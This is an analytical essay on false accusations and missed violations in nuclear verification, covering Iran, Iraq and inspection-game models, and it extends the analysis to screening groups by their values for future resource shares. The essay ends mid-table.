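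On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan. Seventeen months after Iran declared the plant, the agency still did not know exactly where it was, what condition it was in or whether it contained nuclear material. Reuters reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network targeted in 2025. Inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed that June. In the previous quarter they had inspected only Bushehr, which was undamaged, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

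The 440.9 kg figure therefore shows what Iran probably had on the day the bombing started. Nobody outside Iran can confirm how much remains, where it is or whether Iran has processed it since. Grossi said in March 2026 that his agency believed a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels. An analyst who assumed that Iran had taken the missing uranium for a weapon would repeat the American mistake over Iraq's unaccounted-for chemical agent. But assuming that all of it is safely in the tunnels would mean trusting a state with a history of hiding nuclear work.

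Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is also hard to interpret, because a government hiding a weapons programme would give the same reasons as one that feared another air raid. Iran cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). These reasons are plausible for a country at war whose enemies would like to know where its uranium is. Western governments reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to a visit and that inspectors are ready to go.

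### Would a rule about conduct have worked better?

Under the rule, Iran is clearly in breach in late 2026. It has a legal duty to account for its uranium and admit inspectors, and it has done neither. Governments can establish this without knowing what Mojtaba Khamenei wants. The Board followed this approach in June 2025 and September 2026, and its findings are much easier to defend than any claim about a secret decision.

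But clearer findings did not produce the prompt, agreed enforcement that Acton hoped for. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2009) summary of a talk he gave that year, he called the Security Council's inability to respond quickly and robustly the central problem. He thought it would help if governments agreed that safeguards violations also violated the NPT. In 2025 Israel went to war the day after the Board's finding, and in 2026 the expected vetoes made the referral largely symbolic. Arguments about motive make enforcement harder, but governments also disagree because their interests in Iran differ, which a better definition of non-compliance cannot change.

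Governments also need some idea of Iran's purpose to choose a response. If Iran wants its uranium mainly as a bargaining chip, governments could offer to lift sanctions in exchange for it. If Iran has decided to build a bomb, it might accept such an offer only to gain time. The most useful evidence would be signs of work that a bargaining chip does not require, such as turning the uranium into metal and shaping it into a weapon core. Even such work would leave some doubt, since a state might learn to make a core without having decided to build a weapon.

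## Can a verifier avoid both missed violations and false accusations?

With a given body of evidence, a verifier can make one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common. Better evidence can reduce both, but will rarely eliminate either. Suspects also react to the verifier's behavior, and have less reason to stay honest if it punishes innocent parties too often.

### A stricter threshold or better evidence

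The yearly plutonium balance at the pilot-scale reprocessing plant is uncertain by about 8 kg. Inspectors have to decide how large a gap in the accounts should set off an alarm. The table shows what happens with three alarm thresholds, and then at an imaginary plant with measurements four times as precise.

| Uncertainty of the balance | Gap that sets off the alarm | False alarms at an honest plant | Thefts of 8 kg that inspectors miss |
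|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 19 kg | 1% | 91% |
| 8 kg | 8 kg | 16% | 50% |
| 8 kg | 4 kg | 31% | 31% |
| 2 kg | 4 kg | 2% | 2% |

The evidence is equally good in the first three rows. Inspectors who require a large gap before alleging theft protect honest operators but miss most thefts. Accepting a smaller gap catches more thefts but leads to more false accusations. Both errors become rare only in the last row, where the figures for an honest plant and a robbed one hardly overlap.

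More evidence does not always help a verifier tell a violation from innocent activity. In 2002 American analysts had far more satellite pictures of Iraqi depots than a year earlier, but trucks look much the same whether or not they carry chemical shells. The dimensions of Iraq's old rocket would have helped more in judging whether the tubes Iraq sought were for rockets or centrifuges, because only tubes meant for that rocket had to match them.

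Analysts can also get better at reading the evidence they have. American analysts apparently did so around 1960, when they sharply reduced their false alarms without missing more weapons programmes.

### When to act

Even with good evidence, a government has to decide how sure it needs to be. Let p be the probability that the suspect is in violation, A the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a missed violation. If the government acts, it expects to lose (1 − p) × A. If it does nothing, it expects to lose p × M. It should therefore act when

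p × M > (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p > A / (A + M)

If a missed violation and a false accusation are equally bad, the threshold for making an accusation is a 50% probability of a violation. The threshold falls to 10% if a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false accusation, and rises to 90% if the reverse is true. Two officials who both put the probability at 30% can therefore disagree about whether to make an accusation without either misreading the evidence.

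A is how much worse it is to act against an innocent party than to leave it alone, and M is how much worse it is to leave a guilty party alone than to act against it. Both depend on the action. Another inspection does an innocent state very little harm, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify one. Sanctions need stronger grounds, and an invasion needs much stronger grounds. A government that used the same threshold for all three would either ignore useful warnings or go to war on poor evidence.

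The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Waiting makes sense if the next inspection could change the decision and the suspect cannot do much harm in the meantime.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a state has hidden weapons, which is odds of 4 to 1. Inspectors then search and find nothing. If there are no weapons, they were bound to find nothing. If there are weapons, they must have missed them. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

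If each round of inspections has a 50% chance of finding any hidden weapons, each round that finds nothing halves the odds that they exist. Three independent rounds that find nothing lower the odds from 4:1 to 1:2, so the analyst's estimated probability of hidden weapons falls to about 33%.

Suppose a second analyst thinks the state hides things so well that each round would find the weapons only 10% of the time. Each clean round then multiplies the odds by 0.9. After three clean rounds, this analyst's belief has fallen only to about 74%, and it would take 20 to bring it down to 33%. If the two errors are equally bad, the first analyst should now oppose action and the second should support it, although they started with the same belief and read the same three reports.

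If an analyst is convinced that inspectors could never find the weapons, clean inspections should not change the analyst's belief that the weapons exist. This position is logically consistent, but the accusation then rests entirely on other evidence, which needs to be strong.

Most analysts will be unsure how skilled the state is at hiding weapons. Suppose the analyst initially thinks that, if there are weapons, the 50% and 10% detection rates are equally likely. After three clean rounds, the probability of hidden weapons falls from 80% to 63%. But the probability of *well-hidden* weapons (the 10% case) rises from 40% to 54%, because the searches have nearly ruled out badly hidden ones. So the CIA was half right to take years of fruitless searches as a sign that Iraq's mobile biological plants were well hidden. The searches did make it more likely that any such plants were well hidden, but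 they also made it less likely that the plants existed.

Three rounds of inspection provide three rounds' worth of evidence only if they are independent. If every team visits the same buildings, later teams will miss whatever the first one missed. In the extreme case they add no evidence, and belief stays at the 67% it reached after the first round. Inspectors can reduce this problem by using different methods. In early 2003 the IAEA examined purchase records, rocket designs and air samples as well as buildings, and a revived nuclear programme would have had to escape all of these checks.

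### When compliance pays

A suspect that knows about the inspections can decide whether to cheat. Let D be the probability that the verifier detects cheating, F the probability that it falsely accuses an honest party, b the penalty and g the gain from undetected cheating. A cheat expects to get (1 − D) × g − D × b. An honest party gains nothing and may still be punished, so it expects −F × b. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

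(D − F) × b ≥ (1 − D) × g

Suppose the penalty and the gain are both 10, and the verifier detects 60% of cheating. A cheat has a 40% chance of gaining 10 and a 60% chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 2. If the verifier never accuses the innocent, an honest party loses nothing, so the party complies. If the verifier punishes honest parties 20% of the time, honesty also loses 2 on average, and the two choices are equal. At 30%, honesty loses 3 and cheating is the better choice, even though the expected result of cheating hasn't changed.

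A heavier penalty can compensate for false accusations only up to a point. With the same gain and detection rate, the penalty must be at least 10 if the verifier punishes 20% of honest parties, and at least 40 if it punishes half of them. At 60%, no penalty is large enough, because the verifier punishes honest parties as often as cheaters. Iraq's leaders came to believe they were in roughly this position over sanctions.

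A heavier penalty also does more harm when an accusation is false, so the verifier should demand stronger proof before imposing it and will then catch fewer cheats.

The reprocessing plant shows how much better evidence can reduce the penalty needed to deter theft. If the operator were penalized after every alarm, the 19 kg alarm would deter a theft only if the penalty was about 11 times the gain. The penalty would need to be about one and a half times the gain with the 8 kg alarm, and slightly less than the gain with the 4 kg alarm. At the more precise plant, a fortieth of the gain would be enough.

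More false accusations weaken deterrence if detection stays the same. But when inspectors lower the alarm threshold from 19 kg to 4 kg, they also catch many more thefts, which strengthens deterrence more than the added false accusations weaken it. At the lower threshold, inspectors would punish honest operators in almost a third of years.

A verifier can soften this by investigating an alarm before it punishes anyone. In a model by the mathematician Rudolf Avenhaus, a false alarm costs the inspected state less than a proven violation does. If that smaller cost is f, the state complies when

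D × b − F × f ≥ (1 − D) × g

In the example where cheating was the better choice, the verifier detected 60% of cheating and punished 30% of honest parties. If a false alarm reduced the honest party's payoff by only 1 instead of 10, the left side would be 5.7 and compliance would again be the better choice. An IAEA inquiry that ends with someone finding the missing plutonium in a pipe reduces the harm of a false alarm in this way. But an inquiry also gives cheats a chance to invent an excuse, so it helps only if inspectors can test the explanations.

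### Why some cheating persists

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector and a party that may want to break the rules, in which each takes the other's choices into account. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s. It presents inspection as an extension of an ordinary statistical test, with the difference that the inspected party may arrange the data to mislead the inspector.

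*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport. If the company never checked tickets, nobody who cared only about money would buy one. If it checked everybody, everybody would buy a ticket and the checks would waste money. The company would then cut the checks, and passengers would start dodging fares again.

The only stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, is one in which neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Here the company checks just often enough to make a passenger indifferent between paying and dodging, and passengers dodge just often enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks. If a ticket costs 3, the fine is 60 and each check costs 1.50, the company checks one passenger in 20, and one passenger in 40 travels without a ticket.

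In practice, the checks may not pay for themselves. A newspaper reported in 1997 that Munich's inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away. A state under inspection has far more opportunity than they did to learn an inspector's habits.

Avenhaus then applies the same reasoning to arms control. If there are no false alarms and inspections cost nothing, a good enough detection rate produces full compliance. In the example with equal penalty and gain, anything above 50% is enough. False alarms change this result, because checking an honest state now risks harm to both sides. An inspector who was sure that a state was honest would rather not check it, and a state that was sure of this would cheat. So some cheating persists even when inspections are good enough to deter a state that knows they are coming.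 Its probability in equilibrium is

1 / (1 + R × D / F)

where R is how much the inspector gains by catching a violation instead of missing it, divided by what a false alarm costs the inspector. Suppose R is 10 and the detection rate is 60%. If the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 15%, the probability of cheating rises from about 0.8% to 2.4%.

The inspector can escape this by committing to always check. If the state believes the commitment, it can no longer hope to go unchecked, and the inspector can choose the lowest false alarm rate at which the state prefers to comply. This is an argument for rules that oblige inspectors to visit states they trust. Inspectors can commit to checking often without saying when, which matters because Iraq took advantage of visits that came every April and November.

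Extra checks are not always useful, either. Avenhaus considers a facility where an inspection at the end of each year is certain to reveal any violation. If the penalty is greater than the gain from a whole year of cheating, the state will comply anyway, and extra inspections during the year only add false alarms.

Officials have often criticised these models for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that honesty is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating. The IAEA used to skip this step because it presumed good faith.

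### Attacking a state that is not arming

In 2013 several political scientists argued on the blog Duck of Minerva about whether the invasion of Iraq could have been a rational mistake. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) defended a model in which it could. Rational leaders, in their sense, have well-defined preferences and choose the best option given what they know, though they may turn out to be wrong.

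One state decides whether to build a powerful weapon in secret. Its rival decides whether to attack before the weapon is ready, but cannot see whether the first state is building it. If the rival never attacked, the first state would build. If the rival always attacked, the first state would not waste money on building, so the rival would have no reason to attack. In the stable outcome, the first state sometimes builds and the rival sometimes attacks. Some of those attacks hit a state that is not building anything, and Debs and Monteiro call these wars "mistaken".

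Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker would lose 10 by going to war, which would certainly remove the threat, and 100 by living with a newly armed rival. Attacking an innocent state then wastes 10, and leaving a guilty one alone loses 90 more than attacking it. By the threshold rule, an attack is worthwhile once the chance that the other state is arming exceeds 10%. In equilibrium the other state arms exactly 10% of the time, so if the attacker has no other information, 90% of its attacks are mistaken. If the loss from war were 50, only half of its attacks would be mistaken.

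So the attacks are most often mistaken when the attacker expects to lose little from war compared with the danger it fears. Debs and Monteiro likewise think the conditions that made war in Iraq attractive also made it more likely to be a mistake. They don't regard their explanation as a defence of the invasion.

The model also implies that this kind of war happens only under uncertainty. If the rival could see any attempt to build the weapon, its threat to attack would be credible, and the first state wouldn't try. In the full version, which covers many periods, the rival gets imperfect information about what the first state is doing, and war becomes more likely as that information gets worse.

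In an earlier post, Debs and Monteiro used the model to explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea. American leaders expected an easy victory over Iraq, whereas North Korea could have done enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. A nuclear Iraq also seemed a greater change than a nuclear North Korea, because the United States had few military options against North Korea even before it had a bomb. The attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing, because they made American leaders more afraid of a nuclear Iraq and less confident that their intelligence agencies would notice one in time.

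Debs and Monteiro see the invasion of Iraq as a clear application of the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which was to treat an unlikely but catastrophic threat as if it were certain. By the threshold rule, acting on a probability of 1% makes sense only if a missed violation is at least 99 times as bad as a false accusation. That is very hard to show for an invasion, because the harm from a false accusation includes everyone killed in the war.

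### Lake's behavioural account

The political scientist David Lake thinks this gives the decision-makers too much credit. His *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) assesses the broader theory behind the model, which holds that wars happen when states fail to reach a deal that would have left both better off than fighting. Lake agrees that Iraq had trouble making a believable promise not to arm. But he argues that no promise could have solved the problem, because the Bush administration already believed Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send a clear message to several audiences at once. In Lake's view, both governments caused their own information failures, and scholars need a new theory of war based on how leaders actually think.

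He has not abandoned bargaining theory. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe a general move from seeing war as a pursuit of victory to seeing it as a failure of bargaining.

Lake replied to Debs and Monteiro that there was little uncertainty in Washington, because everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not sure Saddam was arming but could not rule it out. They also pointed out that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade, so the fact that he did so is a poor explanation for why war began in 2003.

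Debs and Monteiro seem right about the audiences, particularly since the captured recordings give little support to the idea that Saddam was bluffing Iran. The October 2002 estimate partly fits each side's account of uncertainty. As Lake's account would suggest, the agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its banned weapons programmes, including the nuclear one. But they had only moderate confidence in their forecast of when Iraq would have a nuclear weapon, and the State Department doubted that it had a comprehensive nuclear programme. The nuclear programme matters most to Debs and Monteiro's argument.

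Lake's account is more convincing on what happened next. A rational attacker should become less suspicious after clean inspections, but the CIA's nuclear analysts later said that only a very well-placed source could have changed their minds. Debs and Monteiro concede that the administration demanded exceptionally strong evidence that Iraq had no weapons. Their model is still consistent with the war if the threshold for attacking was very low, because suspicion might have fallen sharply and still been above it.

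But the threshold is that low only if the war costs little. Lake criticises bargaining theory for ignoring the costs of governing a country after defeating it, and Debs and Monteiro's account of Iraq depends on leaders having expected the war to cost relatively little. In the numerical example, if the war cost 40 instead of 10, the threshold would be 40% instead of 10%. A government that follows the rule correctly can therefore still go to war by mistake if it underestimates the cost of a false accusation.

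### Making weapons more expensive to build

William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, accepted that inspectors can't provide perfect information, but argued that they can still prevent arming by making it more expensive. The cheapest places to build a weapon are usually the obvious ones, such as existing nuclear sites. If inspectors are watching those, a state has to build somewhere more expensive.

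This matters because a worried state can offer its rival concessions in return for not arming. Suppose the two are dividing something worth 100. If the rival armed, it could insist on 60. If arming costs it only 2, it will need an offer of at least 58, which leaves 42 for the worried state. If the worried state expects to get 45 from a war, it would rather fight. Now suppose inspections raise the cost of arming to 10. An offer of 50 is enough, and both sides prefer the deal to a war. (The figures are invented, and they ignore the way such bargaining plays out over time.)

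The inspected state can also gain from this. When arming was cheap, nobody would pay it not to arm, and it risked an attack. But if inspections make arming very expensive, its threat to arm is no longer believable and it receives nothing.

Spaniel's argument is useful because it gives inspectors a goal besides detection. By making cheating slow and costly, inspections might persuade a state to comply even if a determined cheat would probably escape notice. But the argument depends on the other side being willing to offer concessions, which can look like rewarding bad behaviour when the state has a record of cheating.

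Spaniel also argued that imperfect information did not cause the Iraq war. By mid-February 2003, the United States had 100,000 troops in Kuwait, which showed Saddam that the threat was serious. Iraq became much more cooperative, but the Bush administration ignored this instead of negotiating.

Debs and Monteiro replied that Spaniel was relying on Hans Blix's memoirs, and that Blix's reports to the UN had remained ambiguous until the war. This reply is weaker than it seems, because Blix's reports covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the nuclear programme is central to their theory. Mohamed ElBaradei's report on that programme was much clearer.

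Their other answer is better. Even if American leaders had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no weapons programmes, they might still have doubted that they would detect a new programme in time. A clean inspection is evidence about the present, and a government worried about future programmes will also want to know how long inspectors can stay and what would happen if the inspected state expelled them.

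### Inspections that reveal too much

Honest states often don't want inspectors to see as much as possible, even if better evidence can reduce both errors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where its defences are weak, and the inspecting side could use this knowledge in a war.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and another wants to stop it. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the other is tempted to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the first state can safely allow, no deal is possible. If monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that monitoring never produces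 a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still face punishment.

The security risk of inspections affects whether a state lets inspectors in. Once they are in, the state is exposed whether or not it cheats, so the risk gives it no extra reason to cheat and does not appear in the compliance condition. An honest state and a dishonest one may therefore refuse inspections for the same reason.

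Coe and Vaynman found archival evidence that Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces between the world wars partly because it had too few weapons. A government that took this refusal as a sign of hidden weapons would have been wrong. Britain's stocks of some war materials had become dangerously low, and the minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

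The same powers did agree to limit large warships, since battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could easily track them without inspectors. Aircraft were much harder to monitor, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon switch to bombers.

The severity of the conflict depends on what inspectors need to see and what else they would see there. Plants that make nuclear material are usually large and few, and in many countries civilian firms run them. Work on the weapon itself can take place in a small building on a military base and resemble ordinary explosives testing. To rule it out, inspectors would have to visit many bases, and they would learn a great deal about the country's defences in the process. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. The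 deal also left inspectors with less access to the places where they might have found the best evidence of a weapons purpose.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases of a severe conflict. The organisation that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. They argue that Iraq would otherwise have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and that the war would not have happened.

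That goes too far. Fear for Saddam's safety explains only part of Iraq's obstruction, and the United States invaded in early 2003 while inspectors were getting prompt access. Coe and Vaynman also cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that a search thorough enough to satisfy Washington was feasible. But the group could search so freely because the invasion had already removed the government that had something to fear from a search.

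Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections of their own factories. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access. At one Soviet missile plant, inspectors could use a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The Americans knew this would let the Soviet Union hide some violations, but judged it enough to deter serious cheating.

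Another possibility is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying and keeps everything else confidential. Both sides have to trust it to report violations and to keep secrets. The CIA's use of UN inspection teams in Iraq damaged that trust and gave later governments a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out.

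## What carries over to screening claimants by their values?

Some writers hope that groups with different moral views will divide the resources of the long-term future by agreement. But a few groups might want a share in order to be cruel, and a test meant to keep them out would give them a strong reason to lie. Finding out what a group would do with its share is also harder than checking whether a state has broken a particular promise, which is what arms inspectors do. Arms control is more useful for showing how such a test could fail than for designing one that works.

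### Trading across moral disagreement

People who disagree about morality can still make deals that both sides think improve the world. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they value more.

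Even opponents can trade if they both value something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. Suppose each thinks their own side uses money twice as effectively as the other side does. Each would then expect the other's gift to cancel half of their own, leaving the equivalent of $500 for their side. The deal gives Oxfam $2,000, so each should accept it if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

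Ord considers trust the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to the deal, which Ord calls factual trust. Friends can ask each other, and strangers can check receipts or deposit money that they lose if they cheat. A large enough deposit gives people a reason to comply even when cheating is hard to detect. But Victoria also needs to know that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which Paul himself may not know. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and he thinks contract law can do nothing to provide it.

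Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it hoping that others will pay him to stop. Ord doubts this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they thought made things worse.

### Dividing up the galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, applies moral trade to the long-term future. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, and argues that most people are unlikely to come to agree on which ones. Trade might lead to one of those futures even without agreement. Suppose most people want a much better version of ordinary human life, while a small minority of total utilitarians want to create as much happiness as they can. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every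 other galaxy within reach, both would get almost everything they wanted.

In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill calls this kind of compromise the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. But his best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will on average achieve only 5–10% of the value it could.

One reason for caution is that trade works best between groups that want different things. Two groups that each want as many galaxies as possible, for incompatible purposes, have little to offer each other. Groups with similar values can also be poor trading partners. If two religions both prize worship but disagree about which god, each may gain more from a deal with environmentalists than from one with the other religion.

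Threats are a greater danger. Suppose Bob cares deeply about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones. On those views, most of the future's value could be lost even if groups used only a small fraction of all resources to carry out threats. Forethought therefore thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, but doubts that everyone would accept a legal system able to prevent them.

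### The case for refusing some claimants

A *value claimant* is a person, group or other agent that seeks a share of future resources to pursue its values. Most claimants would want things that others find harmless or merely odd. But a sect might want unbelievers to suffer forever and think their suffering is good in itself. There are strong reasons to give such a sect nothing. With a few star systems and advanced technology, it could create more misery than there has ever been on Earth. Its threats would also be easy to believe, because it would be glad to carry them out.

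In principle, everyone else could pay the sect to do something harmless instead. But payment would encourage others to pretend to be cruel, like the man who starts eating meat so that someone will pay him to stop. Will MacAskill suggests that some groups could even alter themselves to produce whatever others most disliked. Excluding cruel groups, by contrast, would tempt them to pose as harmless.

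Excluding people for their values is also dangerous. Forethought warns that a majority might ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. MacAskill compares this to the drug laws of most rich countries, which ban MDMA and psychedelics, arguably the best things money can buy for someone who thinks only pleasure matters.

The people with the best values might also look suspicious. If there is a correct moral view, Forethought expects it to seem very weird, even alien, to most people. Forethought's hope for a good future through trade depends on some minority holding that view, perhaps as few as one person in a million. A panel that excluded people with alarming ideas might exclude that minority.

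Anyone running a test can therefore make two mistakes. *Wrongful inclusion* means granting a share to a claimant who should have been refused, and *wrongful exclusion* means refusing one who should have been accepted. Many wrongful exclusions would also leave the others hardly any richer, because some claimants would be content with a tiny fraction of the available resources. If refused, those claimants would lose nearly everything.

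### How a cruel claimant could pass

The closest work on screening concerns political leaders. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) want reliable tests for very high levels of manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They would use these tests to screen people for highly influential positions, such as head of government or chief executive.

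They think the most dangerous people are the hardest to identify. Psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, many of whom are there because they were impulsive and got caught. Someone equally cruel but with more self-control has no reason to see a therapist and will probably never be convicted of a crime. Many dictators managed to present themselves as selfless.

A clever person can pass an interview or a questionnaire by lying. Former colleagues are harder to fool, but a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. Althaus and Baumann hope that brain scans might eventually provide a test that is harder to fake, for example by detecting pleasure at the sight of someone in pain. But to develop one, researchers would need people they already knew to be malevolent, mostly those who had failed to hide it. An analyst who studied only the weapons programmes that inspectors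 had caught would have a similar problem.

Althaus and Baumann accept that any imperfect test will miss some malevolent people and wrongly label some harmless people as malevolent. They also warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. They still think the tests are worth developing, because people already accept intrusive checks for the most powerful jobs. An American top-secret clearance can involve interviews with former spouses and neighbours, a review of psychiatric records and sometimes a polygraph.

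Even a perfect personality test would not be enough to screen value claimants, because a kind and conscientious person may sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer, while a narcissist may want nothing more harmful than a galaxy full of monuments to himself.

### Lessons from the inspectors

No published work seems to apply arms inspectors' experience to screening groups by their values. The case for doing so is an argument from analogy, and it is convincing only where the same causes would lead to errors in both.

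One such cause is a declaration that is correct but incomplete. Suppose the sect truthfully declares that it wants temples, music and large families, but leaves out its plans for unbelievers. Screeners could question its members about temples for years and find them sincere. They would learn more by asking about subjects the sect had not raised, such as how it would treat members who left or any new kinds of minds it created. They would also need evidence the sect did not control, including sermons meant only for members and accounts from former members. Documents and defectors exposed much of what Iraq and the Soviet Union had left out. But a former member may have a grudge or something to gain, so screeners would have to check the story, as American intelligence failed to do with Curveball.

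Punishing confession could also lead claimants to hide views they have abandoned. Suppose another sect once believed in tormenting unbelievers but gave up the idea a generation ago. If admitting this would disqualify it, its leaders face the cheater's dilemma and may burn the old sermons. Screeners who later find a surviving copy will probably conclude that the sect still holds the old belief. Screeners could reduce this risk by promising not to exclude claimants for views they have abandoned. The sect would have to believe the promise, which would be difficult if rival claimants kept demanding its exclusion. The promise would also help a sect that was still cruel, which could describe its present beliefs as past ones.

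A sect that is still cruel has even less reason to be honest. If it gets nothing for telling the truth, and the test catches 90% of liars, lying gives it a 10% chance of a full share. Screeners could change this by offering any group that admitted its aims a restricted share that couldn't be used for cruelty. If the sect valued the restricted share at more than 10% of a full one, and would get nothing if caught lying, it would do better to confess. A harmless group with a 95% chance of passing the test would have little reason to confess falsely unless the restricted share was worth almost as much to it as a full one.

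This would not work on a sect that wanted only cruelty, since the restricted share would be worthless to it. The approach also depends on a good test. If the test caught only 30% of liars, the restricted share would have to be worth more than 70% of a full one.

Screeners should also hesitate to treat secrecy as a sign of guilt. Members of a religion that has been persecuted may hide their beliefs out of habit. Moral trade gives harmless claimants another reason to stay silent, because others who know what a group most wants or fears can demand more in a trade or make threats. Alice's threat works only because she knows that Bob cares about animals. States have refused arms inspections for similar reasons. A confidential panel could make it safer for claimants to answer, if they trusted it to keep their secrets.

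The analogy also suggests care in choosing the judges. American analysts had no personal claim on Iraq's oil or land, yet many found it easier to go along with the accusation than to challenge it. Claimants who judged each other would have a more direct conflict of interest. If 1,000 claimants were due equal shares and the judges excluded 59 of them, each remaining claimant would get about 6% more. Holding the refused shares in reserve for claimants who later won an appeal would remove that incentive, but judges could still exclude people because they disliked them.

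### Where the analogy breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can check a declaration with physical measurements because plutonium has mass, sheds particles and decays at a known rate. Screeners might find a letter or a witness revealing a claimant's wish to hurt people, but they could not measure that wish and compare the result with the claimant's declaration.

A claimant's values may also change after the test. Forethought points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. With advanced AI, a group might reflect for the equivalent of millions of years. It could describe its values honestly today and later adopt others that nobody, including the group itself, had tested.

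Inspections can also deter a state from building a weapon. People have much less control over what they want than over what they build, so a stricter test of values would not make many cruel people kinder. It would mostly change how well they hid their cruelty and whether they applied.

Timing also matters more in screening claimants than in arms control. The IAEA can correct a mistake about a state in its next yearly conclusion, but a group that has settled a distant galaxy may be out of reach for good. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, which might bind the settlers to terms they accepted before leaving, but someone would still have to think of the right terms in advance. Because a grant may be irreversible, there is good reason to delay it while there is useful evidence to collect. A refusal is easier to undo, but only if nobody else has taken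 the resources in the meantime.

Perhaps the most serious difference is that screeners might never learn about their false accusations. The American error over Iraq came to light because the invasion allowed the Iraq Survey Group to search the country. If a panel refuses a harmless claimant, nobody sees what that claimant would have done with its share, whereas the results of admitting a cruel one may be obvious. Cullen Nutt argued that intelligence agencies tend to react to their last mistake. Screeners who saw only their wrongful inclusions would keep making the test stricter, because they would never see evidence that it was too strict.

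The American analysts who reduced their false alarms around 1960 could see that West Germany and Japan had not built the bombs the analysts had predicted. Screeners could get some similar feedback by giving small shares, under close supervision, to a few refused claimants chosen at random. If nearly all of them behaved well, the test was probably too strict. The result would be misleading if cruel claimants knew about the supervision and behaved well only until it ended.

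### A test of 1,000 claimants

Suppose 1,000 claimants apply for equal shares, and 10 of them are hiding harmful aims. A test catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These figures are invented, and a real test would probably be less accurate because people can easily lie about their aims.

The test catches nine of the ten harmful claimants and misses one. It also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the roughly 59 flagged claimants are harmful. A panel that remembered only that the test was "90% accurate" would badly overestimate the chance that a flagged claimant is harmful.

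Whether the panel should exclude the flagged claimants depends on how bad each error is. If a wrongful inclusion is nine times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the panel should exclude anyone with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, which includes the flagged claimants. The same threshold rule applies to accusing states. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the panel should admit the flagged claimants. The decision switches from admitting to excluding them when a wrongful inclusion is about five and a half times as bad as a wrongful exclusion.

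The table counts each wrongful exclusion as a loss of 1. The last row assumes that everyone the test flags takes a second test that is as accurate as the first and independent of it, and that the panel excludes only those who fail both.

| Policy | Harmful claimants admitted | Harmless claimants excluded | Total cost if wrongful inclusion costs 9 | Total cost if wrongful inclusion costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
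| Admit everyone | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Exclude those who fail one test | 1 | 50 | 59 | 51 |
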